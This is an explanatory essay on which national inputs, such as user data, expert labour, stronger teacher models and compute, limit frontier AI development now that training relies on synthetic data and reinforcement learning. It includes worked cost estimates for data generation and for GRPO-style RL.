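# Which national assets limit frontier AI when training relies on synthetic data and reinforcement learning

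## The inputs to a frontier model and what makes one a national asset

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Building one takes computing power, data and skilled people on a scale that few companies can afford. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, says that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments treat the ability to build such models as part of national power, and most of the debate concerns the United States and China. Observers often describe one country's lead over another as a capability gap, meaning how many months earlier the leader reached the follower's current level.

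Why such a gap persists depends on the inputs to training, which have changed. Developers once relied mainly on text that people had written for other purposes. They now rely increasingly on text that models generate and on practice tasks whose results a program can check. A shortage of any of four inputs might now hold a country's developers back: records of what users do, human experts, access to stronger models, and computing power.

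### How a current model is made

Leading companies disclose little about their methods. An unusually full account comes from Abu Dhabi, where the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released the data, code and logs behind six models and described the work in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest of the six is not a frontier model. In the team's own tests, though, it came first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four open-weight models of about the same date. (An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can download and run.)

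In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. In the K2 project, this stage also took most of the compute, which is the computing power used to train, test and run models, measured in operations or chip-hours. Pretraining a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

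Some of that text was synthetic, meaning it was produced by a model or program instead of recorded from human activity. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining. Engineers are an input too. According to the logs, the largest model's run had to go back to an earlier saved state 40 times, mostly after a sudden jump in its errors. At one point it restarted more than forty times from the same saved state and got past the problem only after going back further. Mid-training, a shorter stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens, then continued the same exercise on longer and more carefully chosen documents, including records of models working through tasks.

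The rest is post-training. Part of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good work written by people or by another model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can spread capabilities quickly, but it requires an existing teacher model, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself.

The other part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a coding task, for example, the developer gives the model a piece of faulty software on a sealed-off computer, with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. Together these form the RL environment. Each complete attempt by the model is called a rollout. Here the grader is a program that tests the repaired software and returns pass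 or fail. After many rollouts on many tasks, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps that led to passes more likely. Repairing software is a verifiable task because a program can check the result. When no program can do this, another model may act as grader, or people may compare answers and pick the better one, which takes someone's time for every judgement.

The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model in this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer what the model does not know. It then merged the five by combining their parameters, which took a few minutes.

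These stages need different kinds and amounts of data. *The Weakest Link*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists trillions of raw tokens for pretraining, millions of curated examples for fine-tuning, and either millions of tasks with solutions or interactive environments for RL.

Developers test the model throughout this process, which takes compute and tasks that the model has not seen in training. After release, the company also gains user behaviour data, such as records of clicks, edits, ratings and conversations. Developers search these records for faults and use them in updates. Serving users also takes compute, which the company cannot then use to train the next model.

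### The older claim about users and labellers

Before language models took over the field, many analysts expected the country with the most internet users and the cheapest labellers to lead in AI. The best-known statement of this view is *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist and former president of Google China. Lee argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, so engineers needed only to be competent, and access to vast quantities of data mattered most. Fortune (2018) summarised the book as saying that China had an overwhelming advantage in data. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reported a speech in Beijing in which Lee made that comparison.

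The slogan reflected the deep-learning systems of the time, which learned from labelled examples. Lee (2018), in *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book, explained that people label data automatically as they browse, by choosing whether to buy or click. More users meant more labels and better-tailored content, which kept the users on the platform. The essay sorts applications into four waves: internet services such as recommendation; business systems that learn from records such as loans and repayments; perception, which includes face and speech recognition; and autonomous machines such as self-driving cars. Lee pointed out that each of these systems did a single job, and that even AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could not play chess.

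Photographs do not come with labels, so for them the claim of a national advantage rested on low wages. *How low-wage workers in data factories are boosting China's AI ambitions* (2018), a New York Times story syndicated in Business Standard, described a firm in Henan province that paid its taggers $400 to $500 a month. Such firms could label 20,000 supermarket photos in three days for a couple of thousand dollars. The story suggested that this might be China's true strength in AI, and the only one the United States could not match. In Time's *‘AI Farms’ Are at the Forefront of China’s Global Ambitions*, a manager in Guizhou said that labour there cost a tenth of what overseas competitors paid. New taggers needed two days of training. Such short training ought to have raised doubts, since any country with low wages can teach a skill that takes two days to learn.

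Critics soon disputed the claim. MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), from a think tank that studied the Chinese economy, split data into five dimensions: quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access. China led on depth, because its apps recorded so much of daily life offline, and on access to footage of public spaces. The United States led on quality and diversity. Diversity matters because a system trained on a billion Chinese faces might still fail in Ethiopia or Norway. Neither country clearly led on quantity. WeChat, the leading Chinese messaging app, had 1.1 billion users, nearly all in China, while Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world.

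CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied a similar argument to weapons in *Messier than Oil*. It concluded that comparing countries by raw volume of data made little sense, because the advantage goes to whoever first has clean, labelled data for a specific application, and shopping records do not help a military system much. Tim Hwang, also writing for CSET, partly accepted the premise that authoritarian states have easier access to data. He argued that democracies should fund methods that need less real-world data, which would make that advantage worth less.

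The argument was reasonable for the products Lee described, because a video app does recommend better with more clicks. But a general language model learns mostly from text, much of which anyone with a web connection can collect, and the economist Stephen Roach (2023) observed that such models benefit from a free flow of ideas, which fits poorly with Chinese censorship. In 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation still listed among China's data advantages its more than one billion internet users, compared with 316 million in the United States, and its more than 700 million surveillance cameras, arguing that they yield more material for pretraining. Posts and conversations may do so, but clicks and street footage do not fit well in any of the three rows of the group's table, at least for a model that works in language and code.

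### What changed after o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model later that year. The company had used RL to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Other developers followed, putting growing effort into RL on verifiable tasks and into model-generated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used, while earlier improvements came largely from pretraining bigger models with more data and compute.

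Reinforcement learning and synthetic data weaken the link between a model's users and its capability. In RL on verifiable tasks, a program grades the model's own attempts and the model trains on the results, without needing user feedback. Synthetic data also reduces the human labour needed for post-training.

MacroPolo raised this possibility in 2019, after AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, had learned Go by playing against itself, without human games. Its article argued that if such methods proved widely applicable, user data would lose value while advanced chips and research talent gained it. This forecast was good but incomplete. Accounting and medicine don't come with fixed rules and a winner as Go does, so somebody has to build the environment and write the grader. The people who do this have little in common with the photo taggers of Henan. *America Must Protect Its Training Data*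 (Dagher, 2026) reports that an American vendor hired professionals with nearly 13 years of experience on average for one recent set of simulated workplaces. Pretraining also remains important, as the K2 project's compute use shows.

### Four tests for a national asset

An input can be indispensable to training and still give no country an edge. Four questions help to tell the cases apart.

1. Is the input a binding constraint? A binding constraint is the input of which a little more would raise capability most, given what a developer already has.
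2. Do some countries hold much more of it than others?
3. Is it hard to buy, copy or replace?
4. Can a government keep it from others?

Suppose two towns each have a bakery. Both bakeries need water to make bread, but more water would not yield more loaves, every tap supplies it, and neither mayor can cut off the other town. Now suppose one bakery owes its reputation to an old sourdough starter that the other lacks and badly wants. A spoonful is enough to grow a new supply, so the advantage lasts only until somebody carries one to the other town. Finally, suppose both bakeries sell every loaf they can bake, one town has nine ovens and the other has one, and the only oven-maker for miles lives in the first town and needs the mayor's permission to sell elsewhere. For ovens, the answer to all four questions is yes: both bakeries need them, another oven would yield more bread, one town has far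 more than the other, and its mayor can block sales to the other town.

Every developer needs trillions of tokens of public web text, and most can get them. The K2 Team's 21.6 terabytes of training data took great effort to make, but anyone may now download them. Of these inputs, chips look most like a national asset, which is why Washington restricts their export.

The first question needs the most care. AI systems are only as strong as their weakest input, in the view of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Taken literally, that means

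capability = min(compute, energy, data, talent),

with each input measured by the level of capability it could support. Only the scarcest input counts, and more of anything else goes to waste. Actual training is more forgiving. A developer short of human-written text can spend compute on making synthetic text, and a developer short of experts can imitate a stronger model. A shortage therefore often appears as a higher cost and not as a dead stop, and once somebody relieves one constraint another takes its place.

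The answer also depends on whether the question is about a single model or a whole industry. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute at 77% and China's at 12%, but still predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. Its analogy was a factory with few production lines, which can still turn out one flagship product but cannot make many products or try out many designs.

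Surveillance footage, unlike web text, is a resource one country can keep largely to itself. China has far more of it than anyone else, foreigners cannot easily buy or copy it, and Beijing can withhold it. It may well have been the binding constraint on face recognition in 2018. But it is not much of an asset for frontier language models, because another million hours of street video would do very little for a model meant to repair software.

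### "A national strategic asset"

Dagher, who wants to bar American data vendors from selling to Chinese developers, cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as calling high-quality training data "a national strategic asset". In the unofficial copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the sentence begins "High-quality data has become a national strategic asset", without the word "training". It appears under the heading "Build World-Class Scientific Datasets", and in the next sentence the plan states that other countries have raced ahead in collecting scientific data.

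The measures that follow fit that heading. They include quality standards for biological, chemical and materials data, secure facilities for work with restricted federal data, and a possible programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal land. Training AI models is one of the stated uses, so Dagher's reading has some basis, but the plan covers scientific measurements, not commercially built practice tasks. It also recommends that researchers release more of their datasets to the public, and a government cannot keep published data from its rivals.

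The commercial evidence in Dagher's article is stronger than the appeal to the plan. AI developers spend billions a year on expert-built data, find it costly to change vendors, and pay four to five times as much for exclusive use. This suggests that the data is scarce and hard to replace. But the article also reports that the top six Chinese labs together spend more than $500 million a year with American vendors. So far, Chinese labs with money have not found this data hard to buy, and almost no American law stops them.

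## How synthetic data is made and what it costs

### The supply of human text

Developers turned to synthetic data partly because the web is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much public human text exists and when training sets would grow as large. The 2024 revision estimated that the web indexed by search engines held about 510 trillion tokens. It assumed that 10–40% of this was good enough for training and that a model could usefully train on it more than once. The research institute Epoch AI, which produced the work, estimated the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets then had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Thirtyfold growth at that rate takes about four years, so the median estimate for when training sets would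 match the stock was 2028, within a range of 2026 to 2032.

Elon Musk claimed that the supply of training text ran out in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an October article in China's Science and Technology Daily, still expected it to run out between 2026 and 2032. A sudden stop was never likely, because developers can reuse text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier findings that up to four passes over a text are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains shrink quickly.

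The content of the available text is a problem as well as its volume. The K2 Team's largest model needed about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate, yet the team still generated trillions of tokens. Web pages contain a lot of chat and few worked solutions, and Yao complains that they contain little about medicine, law and precision manufacturing.

*China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Chinese developers can download English text like anyone else, and models can translate it, so the shortage probably matters most for knowledge that exists mainly in Chinese, such as local law.

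### Rewriting existing documents

The cheapest method is to have a language model rewrite web pages that people wrote, for example as tutorials, and to add the results to the pretraining text. The facts stay roughly the same, but the new version may spell out a calculation that the original skipped.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many such instructions. For each one, they rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens and mixed the result half and half with original web text. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on the mixture and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The best ordinary web dataset gave a score of 13.8, while rewriting pages as tutorials, lists of questions and answers, tables or maths problems gave between 14.3 and 15.3. Using a bigger model to do the rewriting hardly helped. With the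 maths instruction, a 1-billion-parameter rewriter led to a score of 15.3 and a 27-billion-parameter one to 14.8.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost less than $40,000 at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. An earlier project that used a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite text needed about 352,000 GPU-hours to produce 400 billion tokens.

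### Generating problems and discarding failures

Post-training needs problems with answers. A developer can have a model write a problem and attempt it many times, then keep the problem only if the attempts pass some check. For code, the check can be a set of tests. For exam questions, the developer often treats the most common answer as correct.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data RL*, tested how little human input this requires. Their method starts from a short description of a task, such as school maths problems or questions from the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the description into keywords, which a search program used to find passages in Wikipedia, WikiHow and Stack Exchange. GPT-4o then wrote 500 questions based on these passages, choosing each answer by a vote among 16 attempts. The student model, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's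 Qwen family, tried the questions, and GPT-4o wrote harder versions of those it solved and easier versions of those it failed. Finally, the student attempted every question 64 times, and the researchers trained it with RL on 500 that it solved only occasionally.

On the school maths benchmark GSM8K, the student's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 91.7%. RL on 500 human-written problems gave 91.2%, and RL on all 7,473 available problems gave 92.1%. The method did less well in medicine, where accuracy on the licensing questions rose from 53.0% to 61.9%, compared with 64.4% for RL on 500 human-written questions. GPT-4o, the generator, scored 91.5% on the licensing questions, so most of its medical knowledge did not transfer to the student.

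The choice of student model also mattered. RL did not improve the reasoning of a small base model from Meta's Llama family, whether the data was human or synthetic. The researchers attribute this to the base model's failure to check and revise its own work. This suggests that the 500 questions mostly brought out skills Qwen already had from pretraining. The method also uses passages that people wrote, although the paper's subtitle says that a task definition is all you need.

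Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, took on harder material. At Tsinghua University and Microsoft, they trained models for programming contests without directly using any human-written problem, solution or test in post-training. They worked in five steps:

1. GPT-4o listed the algorithms and techniques in 10,000 existing code samples, then expanded the list.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini combined compatible items into new problems.
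3. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote test inputs. R1 and a large Qwen model wrote several solutions to each problem.
4. A program ran the solutions on the inputs and took the most common output as correct. It then picked the solution that did best, giving extra weight to difficult inputs, and confirmed the choice on inputs it had held back.
5. OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted the problems, and the researchers threw out the 37% or so on which it never succeeded, since these were probably ambiguous or incomplete.

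Producing 200,000 verified examples took 1.6 million generated solutions and about 24 million program runs. Imitating these examples raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 17.5% to 60.3% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. RL on 40,000 synthetic tasks added another 2.6 points. The same starting model reached 53.6% after training on 28,000 real contest problems with about 26 solutions each. The variety of synthetic problems seems to explain the difference, because the model scored only 52.5% when trained on 25,000 of them with eight solutions each. Filtering also helped, as training on verified solutions to 64,000 problems gave a score of 53.4%, compared with 47.0% for unverified solutions.

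"Wholly synthetic" is a generous description because the list of techniques came from human code and the teachers had learned from human text. Better teachers also made better data. With 32,000 problems, the student reached 27.7% using data from a single open-weight teacher and 35.9% using data from the proprietary pipeline. This gives developers a reason to generate data with a rival's stronger model. Larger projects still collect problems. The 550-billion-parameter contest model in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) used large-scale problem curation together with synthetic reasoning.

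### Self-play

In self-play, a model sets its own practice tasks. The idea is older than language models. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself in the 1990s, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero extended the method of AlphaGo Zero from Go to chess and shogi. Because each program played against itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was. Outside games, where there are no rules to determine the winner, researchers have had to find another way to score the model's attempts.

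Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero in 2025, and *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play, outlines the procedure. One model both sets and solves small programming puzzles, starting from a trivial program that returns its input. In some puzzles the model must predict a program's output, in others it must find an input that gives a stated output, and in the rest it must write a program to fit some examples. A separate program runs the code to check each answer. If the model solves a fraction *r* of its attempts at a puzzle, it earns a reward of 1 − *r* for having set it, so harder puzzles earn more, but a puzzle it never solves earns nothing. No human writes the puzzles, although the model has already been pretrained on human text. Guo and colleagues point out that tests of this approach covered only maths and code.

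Some of its successors use human material again. Among the methods that *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares, SPICE generates questions from documents and R-Few uses labelled examples. *G-Zero* (2026) instead drops the outside check so that it can work on open-ended writing, and relies on an internal signal of how hard a question is and how informative a hint about it is. But it is not obvious how a signal that comes entirely from the model could expose a mistake the model is confident about.

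One successor from 2026 applies self-play to pretraining. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) started two models from random parameters and gave them no text. One model writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle run any program. The other learns to predict the bytes those programs output. When they tested the second model on natural data it had never seen, its error fell predictably as they used more compute for self-play. Of the successors, this one is the most relevant to the question of national assets because it makes training data from compute alone. It is still a proof of concept. Learning to predict patterns in bytes may give a model a head start on English, but it cannot teach the model facts about the world, such as which drugs interact.

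### What a generated token costs

To generate one token, a model with *N* parameters uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or about 2*N* operations in all. Training on a token takes about 6*N* operations, 2*N* to make the prediction and 4*N* to work out how to adjust the parameters. If the developer keeps every generated token, generating the data therefore takes about a third as much computation as training on it.

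Usually the developer does not. If one generated token in ten survives filtering, each kept token costs 20*N* to make, over three times the cost of training on it. Making it and training on it once then costs 26*N*, compared with 6*N* for a token from the web. More generally, for a generator with *G* parameters and a kept fraction *k*,

cost of making ÷ cost of training = (2*G*/*k*) ÷ 6*N* = *G* ÷ 3*kN*.

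For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, *G* and *N* count only the parameters in use. A rewriter must also read its source, which roughly doubles the 2*G* to 4*G*. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses this 4*G* count.

| Method | Generator and student | Share kept | Making ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|
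| Rewriting | 1.7 billion and 22 billion parameters | all | 0.05 |
| Rewriting | same size | all | 0.67 |
| New problems and solutions | same size | 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| New problems and solutions | same size | 1 in 1,000 | 333 |

The first row matches the largest run by Roberts and colleagues. Rewrites made up 32% of its training text, so generating them added less than 2% to the compute used. X-Coder's data took far more compute to generate, relative to training. Wu and colleagues kept one solution in eight, and their Qwen teacher uses 22 billion parameters for each token, about three times as many as the 7-billion-parameter student. If that teacher had written everything, each kept token would have taken about eight times as much compute to generate as to train on once. The student trained on the data eight times, so generation and training would have used about the same amount of compute.

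Operation counts somewhat understate the chip time needed to generate data, because a model writes its tokens one after another and the chips can spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. The rewriter that Niklaus and colleagues used produced 9,200 tokens a second on each chip. At 4*G* operations per token, that is roughly 6% of an H100's rated speed, and training runs commonly reach several times that percentage. However, a developer can generate the data once and train many models on it. At the speed of that small rewriter, 1,000 H100s could produce 10 trillion tokens, as much as the K2 Team made, in under two weeks. At the speed of the project with the 70-billion-parameter rewriter, they would need about a year.

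Roberts and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on how far compute can stretch a fixed supply of text. In the first, where web text was plentiful, the best share of rewritten text in the training mix rose with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². The 22-billion-parameter model trained on the 32% mix predicted general text better than one trained on web text alone. It also beat the model that produced the rewrites on 10 of 16 collections of text, using a tenth of that model's training compute.

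The other set is closer to the position of a frontier developer that has run short of text and has no stronger model to learn from. The researchers limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of web text. Each rewriter was the same size as the student and was trained on the same text, plus a small set of examples that taught it to rewrite. Repeating the original text for more than about three passes made the students worse. Adding rewrites worked better than repeating the original text at every model size tested, up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest student, the best share of rewrites rose to 71% when the compute budget was enough for 24 passes over the original text.

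Compute can therefore make a limited stock of text go considerably further. It can also create new material for problems with checkable answers. The compute this takes depends mostly on *k* and rises steeply as the problems get harder. A generator that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs 100 times as much compute per kept token as one that succeeds once in ten, and a generator that never succeeds yields nothing, however much compute it uses. A developer with more chips can get data from problems its generator rarely solves. As long as the generator sometimes succeeds, more compute can make up for a shortage of data, so the data is hardly a separate national asset.

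### Model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the one before, an effect they called model collapse. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a phrase appears in one document in a thousand, and a model has learned to use it at exactly that rate. If the model writes a thousand documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. A successor trained only on those documents would then never see it, and neither would any later model in the chain. Mistakes also build up from one generation to the next.

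Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this depends on throwing away the old data. In the original experiments, synthetic text mostly replaced human text, whereas developers more often add it to the data they already have. For a simple linear model, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last. If the datasets accumulate, error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-generation level. Their experiments with small language models and image models showed the same contrast.

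Later work on pretraining mostly supports the reply, though the best mixture differs between studies. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand models and found that the best mixtures contained around 30% rewritten text, while rewrites alone did worse than web text. Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60–80%. Their model scored 12.3 with tutorials alone and 14.3 with web text mixed in, largely because it recovered on tests of everyday common sense. Mixing made almost no difference on maths problems. Roberts and colleagues found that, with enough compute, rewrites alone were best for maths and code. Their web text contained little good material on either, and the rewriting model had trained on plenty.

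Repetitive synthetic data may harm training more than data with errors. One of the rewriters that Niklaus and colleagues tested followed instructions perfectly, but in a larger sample 76% of its outputs began with the same word. Another produced complete solutions only 68% of the time, but its outputs were far more varied, and training on them produced the better model.

Model-written text also enters training sets by accident. According to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), Pew found apparent AI writing on over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release. To limit this, Roberts and colleagues used only pages that web archives had saved before 2023. Developers in any country can use such archives. On this evidence, careless data collection risks collapse, but developers that keep their human text and watch for repetition may still be able to use synthetic text heavily.

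### What synthesis cannot supply

A generator cannot report a fact that appears neither in its parameters nor in the documents it is reading. Information theory has a precise version of this. Let *W* be the facts about the world, *G* everything in the generator and its sources, and *S* the synthetic text. If the generator makes *S* from *G* with no further contact with the world, then

*I*(*W*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *G*),

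where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A student can still outdo its rewriter, because it also reads the original documents and may learn more from them. It can pick up some of what the rewriter knows as well. In the largest experiment by Roberts and colleagues, adding rewrites cut the student's error on program code from 1.11 to 0.69 bits per byte. The rewriter, which had trained on far more code, was still ahead at 0.51. Nothing in this process would tell either model how an experiment that nobody has run will turn out.

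Checking synthetic data can add new information. When a computer runs a program, the output may differ from what the model that wrote it predicted, and training on that output gives the student model information the generator lacked. A vote among models is a weaker check, because it can approve a mistake that most of them share. Wu and colleagues had people audit 150 of their problems and found errors in about one in eight of the chosen solutions, even after filtering. They kept their more strongly verified data for RL, where a wrong answer key directly rewards the wrong behaviour. Their problems were in programming, where checking is easy. To check a treatment plan, somebody has to carry out a trial or a doctor has to write down what a good plan contains.

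## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and where its compute goes

Reinforcement learning replaces human work with compute when a program can check the model's answers. The amount of compute needed depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds at the task.

### One training step

In 2024 DeepSeek introduced a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for a model that does maths, and many developers now use versions of it. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how well an attempt would score. GRPO saves the cost of that network by comparing each attempt with other attempts at the same task, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains. One step works as follows:

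1. The model attempts the task several times. It picks each token partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
2. The grader scores each rollout, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group: advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. Tokens in rollouts with positive advantages become more likely, and tokens in rollouts with negative advantages become less likely. Larger advantages count for more, within a limit on how far one step can go.

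Suppose a model tries 64 times to repair a faulty program and succeeds once. The group mean is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.016) ÷ 0.124, or about +7.9. Each failure gets (0 − 0.016) ÷ 0.124, or about −0.13. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards what it did in the successful attempt and slightly away from what it did in each of the 63 others. If half the attempts had passed, each pass would have got +1 and each failure −1.

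If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 pass, every score equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. These rollouts still take as much compute as any others. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better final results when they left such groups out of the update.

Some developers subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. One is Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding tools and trains its own models, called Composer. Its graders reward good style as well as working code. If every rollout in a group is equally correct, the rewards differ only slightly, because of style, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation greatly magnifies those differences. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for skipping the division. The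 drawback, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that rare successes count for less. The lone success above would get +0.98 instead of +7.9. Khatri and colleagues tried both versions, along with a third that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and found little difference.

RL is an inefficient way to learn because all the tokens in a rollout share a single score, whereas in pretraining every token in a document is a separate test of the model's prediction. A rollout at Cursor can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one bad step among hundreds hardly changes the result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more local signal that the company added for that model. Cursor inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, then trains the model to act without the hint as it would have acted with it.

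### The starting model is an input

If a model passes a task with probability *p*, a group of 64 rollouts has a 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴ chance of including at least one success. The model must therefore make an average of 64 / (1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴) rollouts for each group that contains a success.

| Pass rate | Chance of a success in 64 rollouts | Rollouts per group with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 64 |
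| 2% | 73% | 88 |
| 0.2% | 12% | 532 |
| 0.02% | 1.3% | about 5,000 |

A model with a 2% pass rate can learn from most groups of attempts. At 0.2%, it learns nothing from seven groups in eight, and each further tenfold drop in the pass rate means it takes about ten times as much compute to produce the first group it can learn from. A strong starting model is therefore itself an input to RL.

A developer with a weak starting model can first raise its pass rate by training it to imitate a stronger one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its original base model, and that the share for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was below 0.01%. Before RL, Nvidia's model had trained on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's on worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both did well on benchmarks.

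Tasks that a model nearly always solves are wasteful too. Khatri and colleagues improved their results by permanently removing any problem that the model had solved at least 90% of the time. Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. A fixed collection of tasks therefore loses its value as the model improves.

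Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how much the starting model matters. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on puzzles with known solutions. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 after a little RL and 0.99 after a lot. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The researchers found the same pattern when they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and applied RL at different points.

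These are small models with narrow tasks, but Cursor found something similar with a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen family. It gave copies of the model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then trained them all with identical RL. The copies that predicted code better after the extra pretraining got higher rewards. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute.

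A developer can start from a model that someone else pretrained. For Composer 2, the American company Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, and added pretraining on code, then RL. On a benchmark made from Cursor's own engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 63.9. Once somebody releases a good starting model, developers in other countries can build on it, as Cursor did. They can't do this with the strongest models, because those models' developers keep the parameters private.

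### Rollouts and updates

RL uses compute for rollouts and updates. During rollouts, the model reads a task and writes its answer one token at a time with its parameters fixed, as it does when serving customers. During updates, the algorithm calculates how to change the parameters.

As in the earlier estimate for synthetic data, a model with *N* parameters uses about 2*N* operations to generate a token and 6*N* to train on it. If every rollout goes into one update, generating rollouts takes a quarter of the operations. That share rises when some groups contain no successes and go unused. At a pass rate of 0.2%, the model must generate about 8.3 groups for each one with a success, so it uses nearly 17*N* operations on generation for every 6*N* on training. Generation then takes almost three quarters of the total.

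Rollouts often take an even larger share of the time because, as with synthetic data, the chips spend much of it reading parameters from memory. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision but read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. At that precision, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 billion bytes. Reading it once takes nearly 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 16 microseconds. A chip working on a single rollout would therefore spend almost all its time waiting for memory.

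Developers run many rollouts together so that each reading of the parameters serves hundreds of them. But the chip must also keep a record of the text so far for each rollout, and read it again to write each new token. These records grow with every token, so memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, may still limit how fast it generates long rollouts. An update has less of this problem because the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens for each reading of the parameters. A chip with fast memory can therefore be more useful for RL than its modest arithmetic speed suggests.

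Because the jobs differ, developers often give them separate chips. Khatri and colleagues used one set of GPUs to generate rollouts and another to update the parameters, and compared two ways of coordinating them. In one, the first set finishes a batch of rollouts before the second begins updating. In the other, the first set generates rollouts continuously and receives new parameters as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of a rollout. The final results were similar, but the continuous method used much less compute to reach them because fewer chips sat idle. Idle time is a particular problem with coding tasks. One rollout may finish quickly while another is still installing a software package, according to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 Cursor talk.

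Rollouts can run on chips in different countries. Cursor ran the rollouts for Composer 2 in the United States and Europe. After each training step, it sent only the changes to the parameters, a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model, through ordinary cloud storage, so the rollout clusters needed no direct link to the training cluster. A developer without one huge data centre could therefore assemble a good deal of RL compute from smaller ones, including rented ones abroad.

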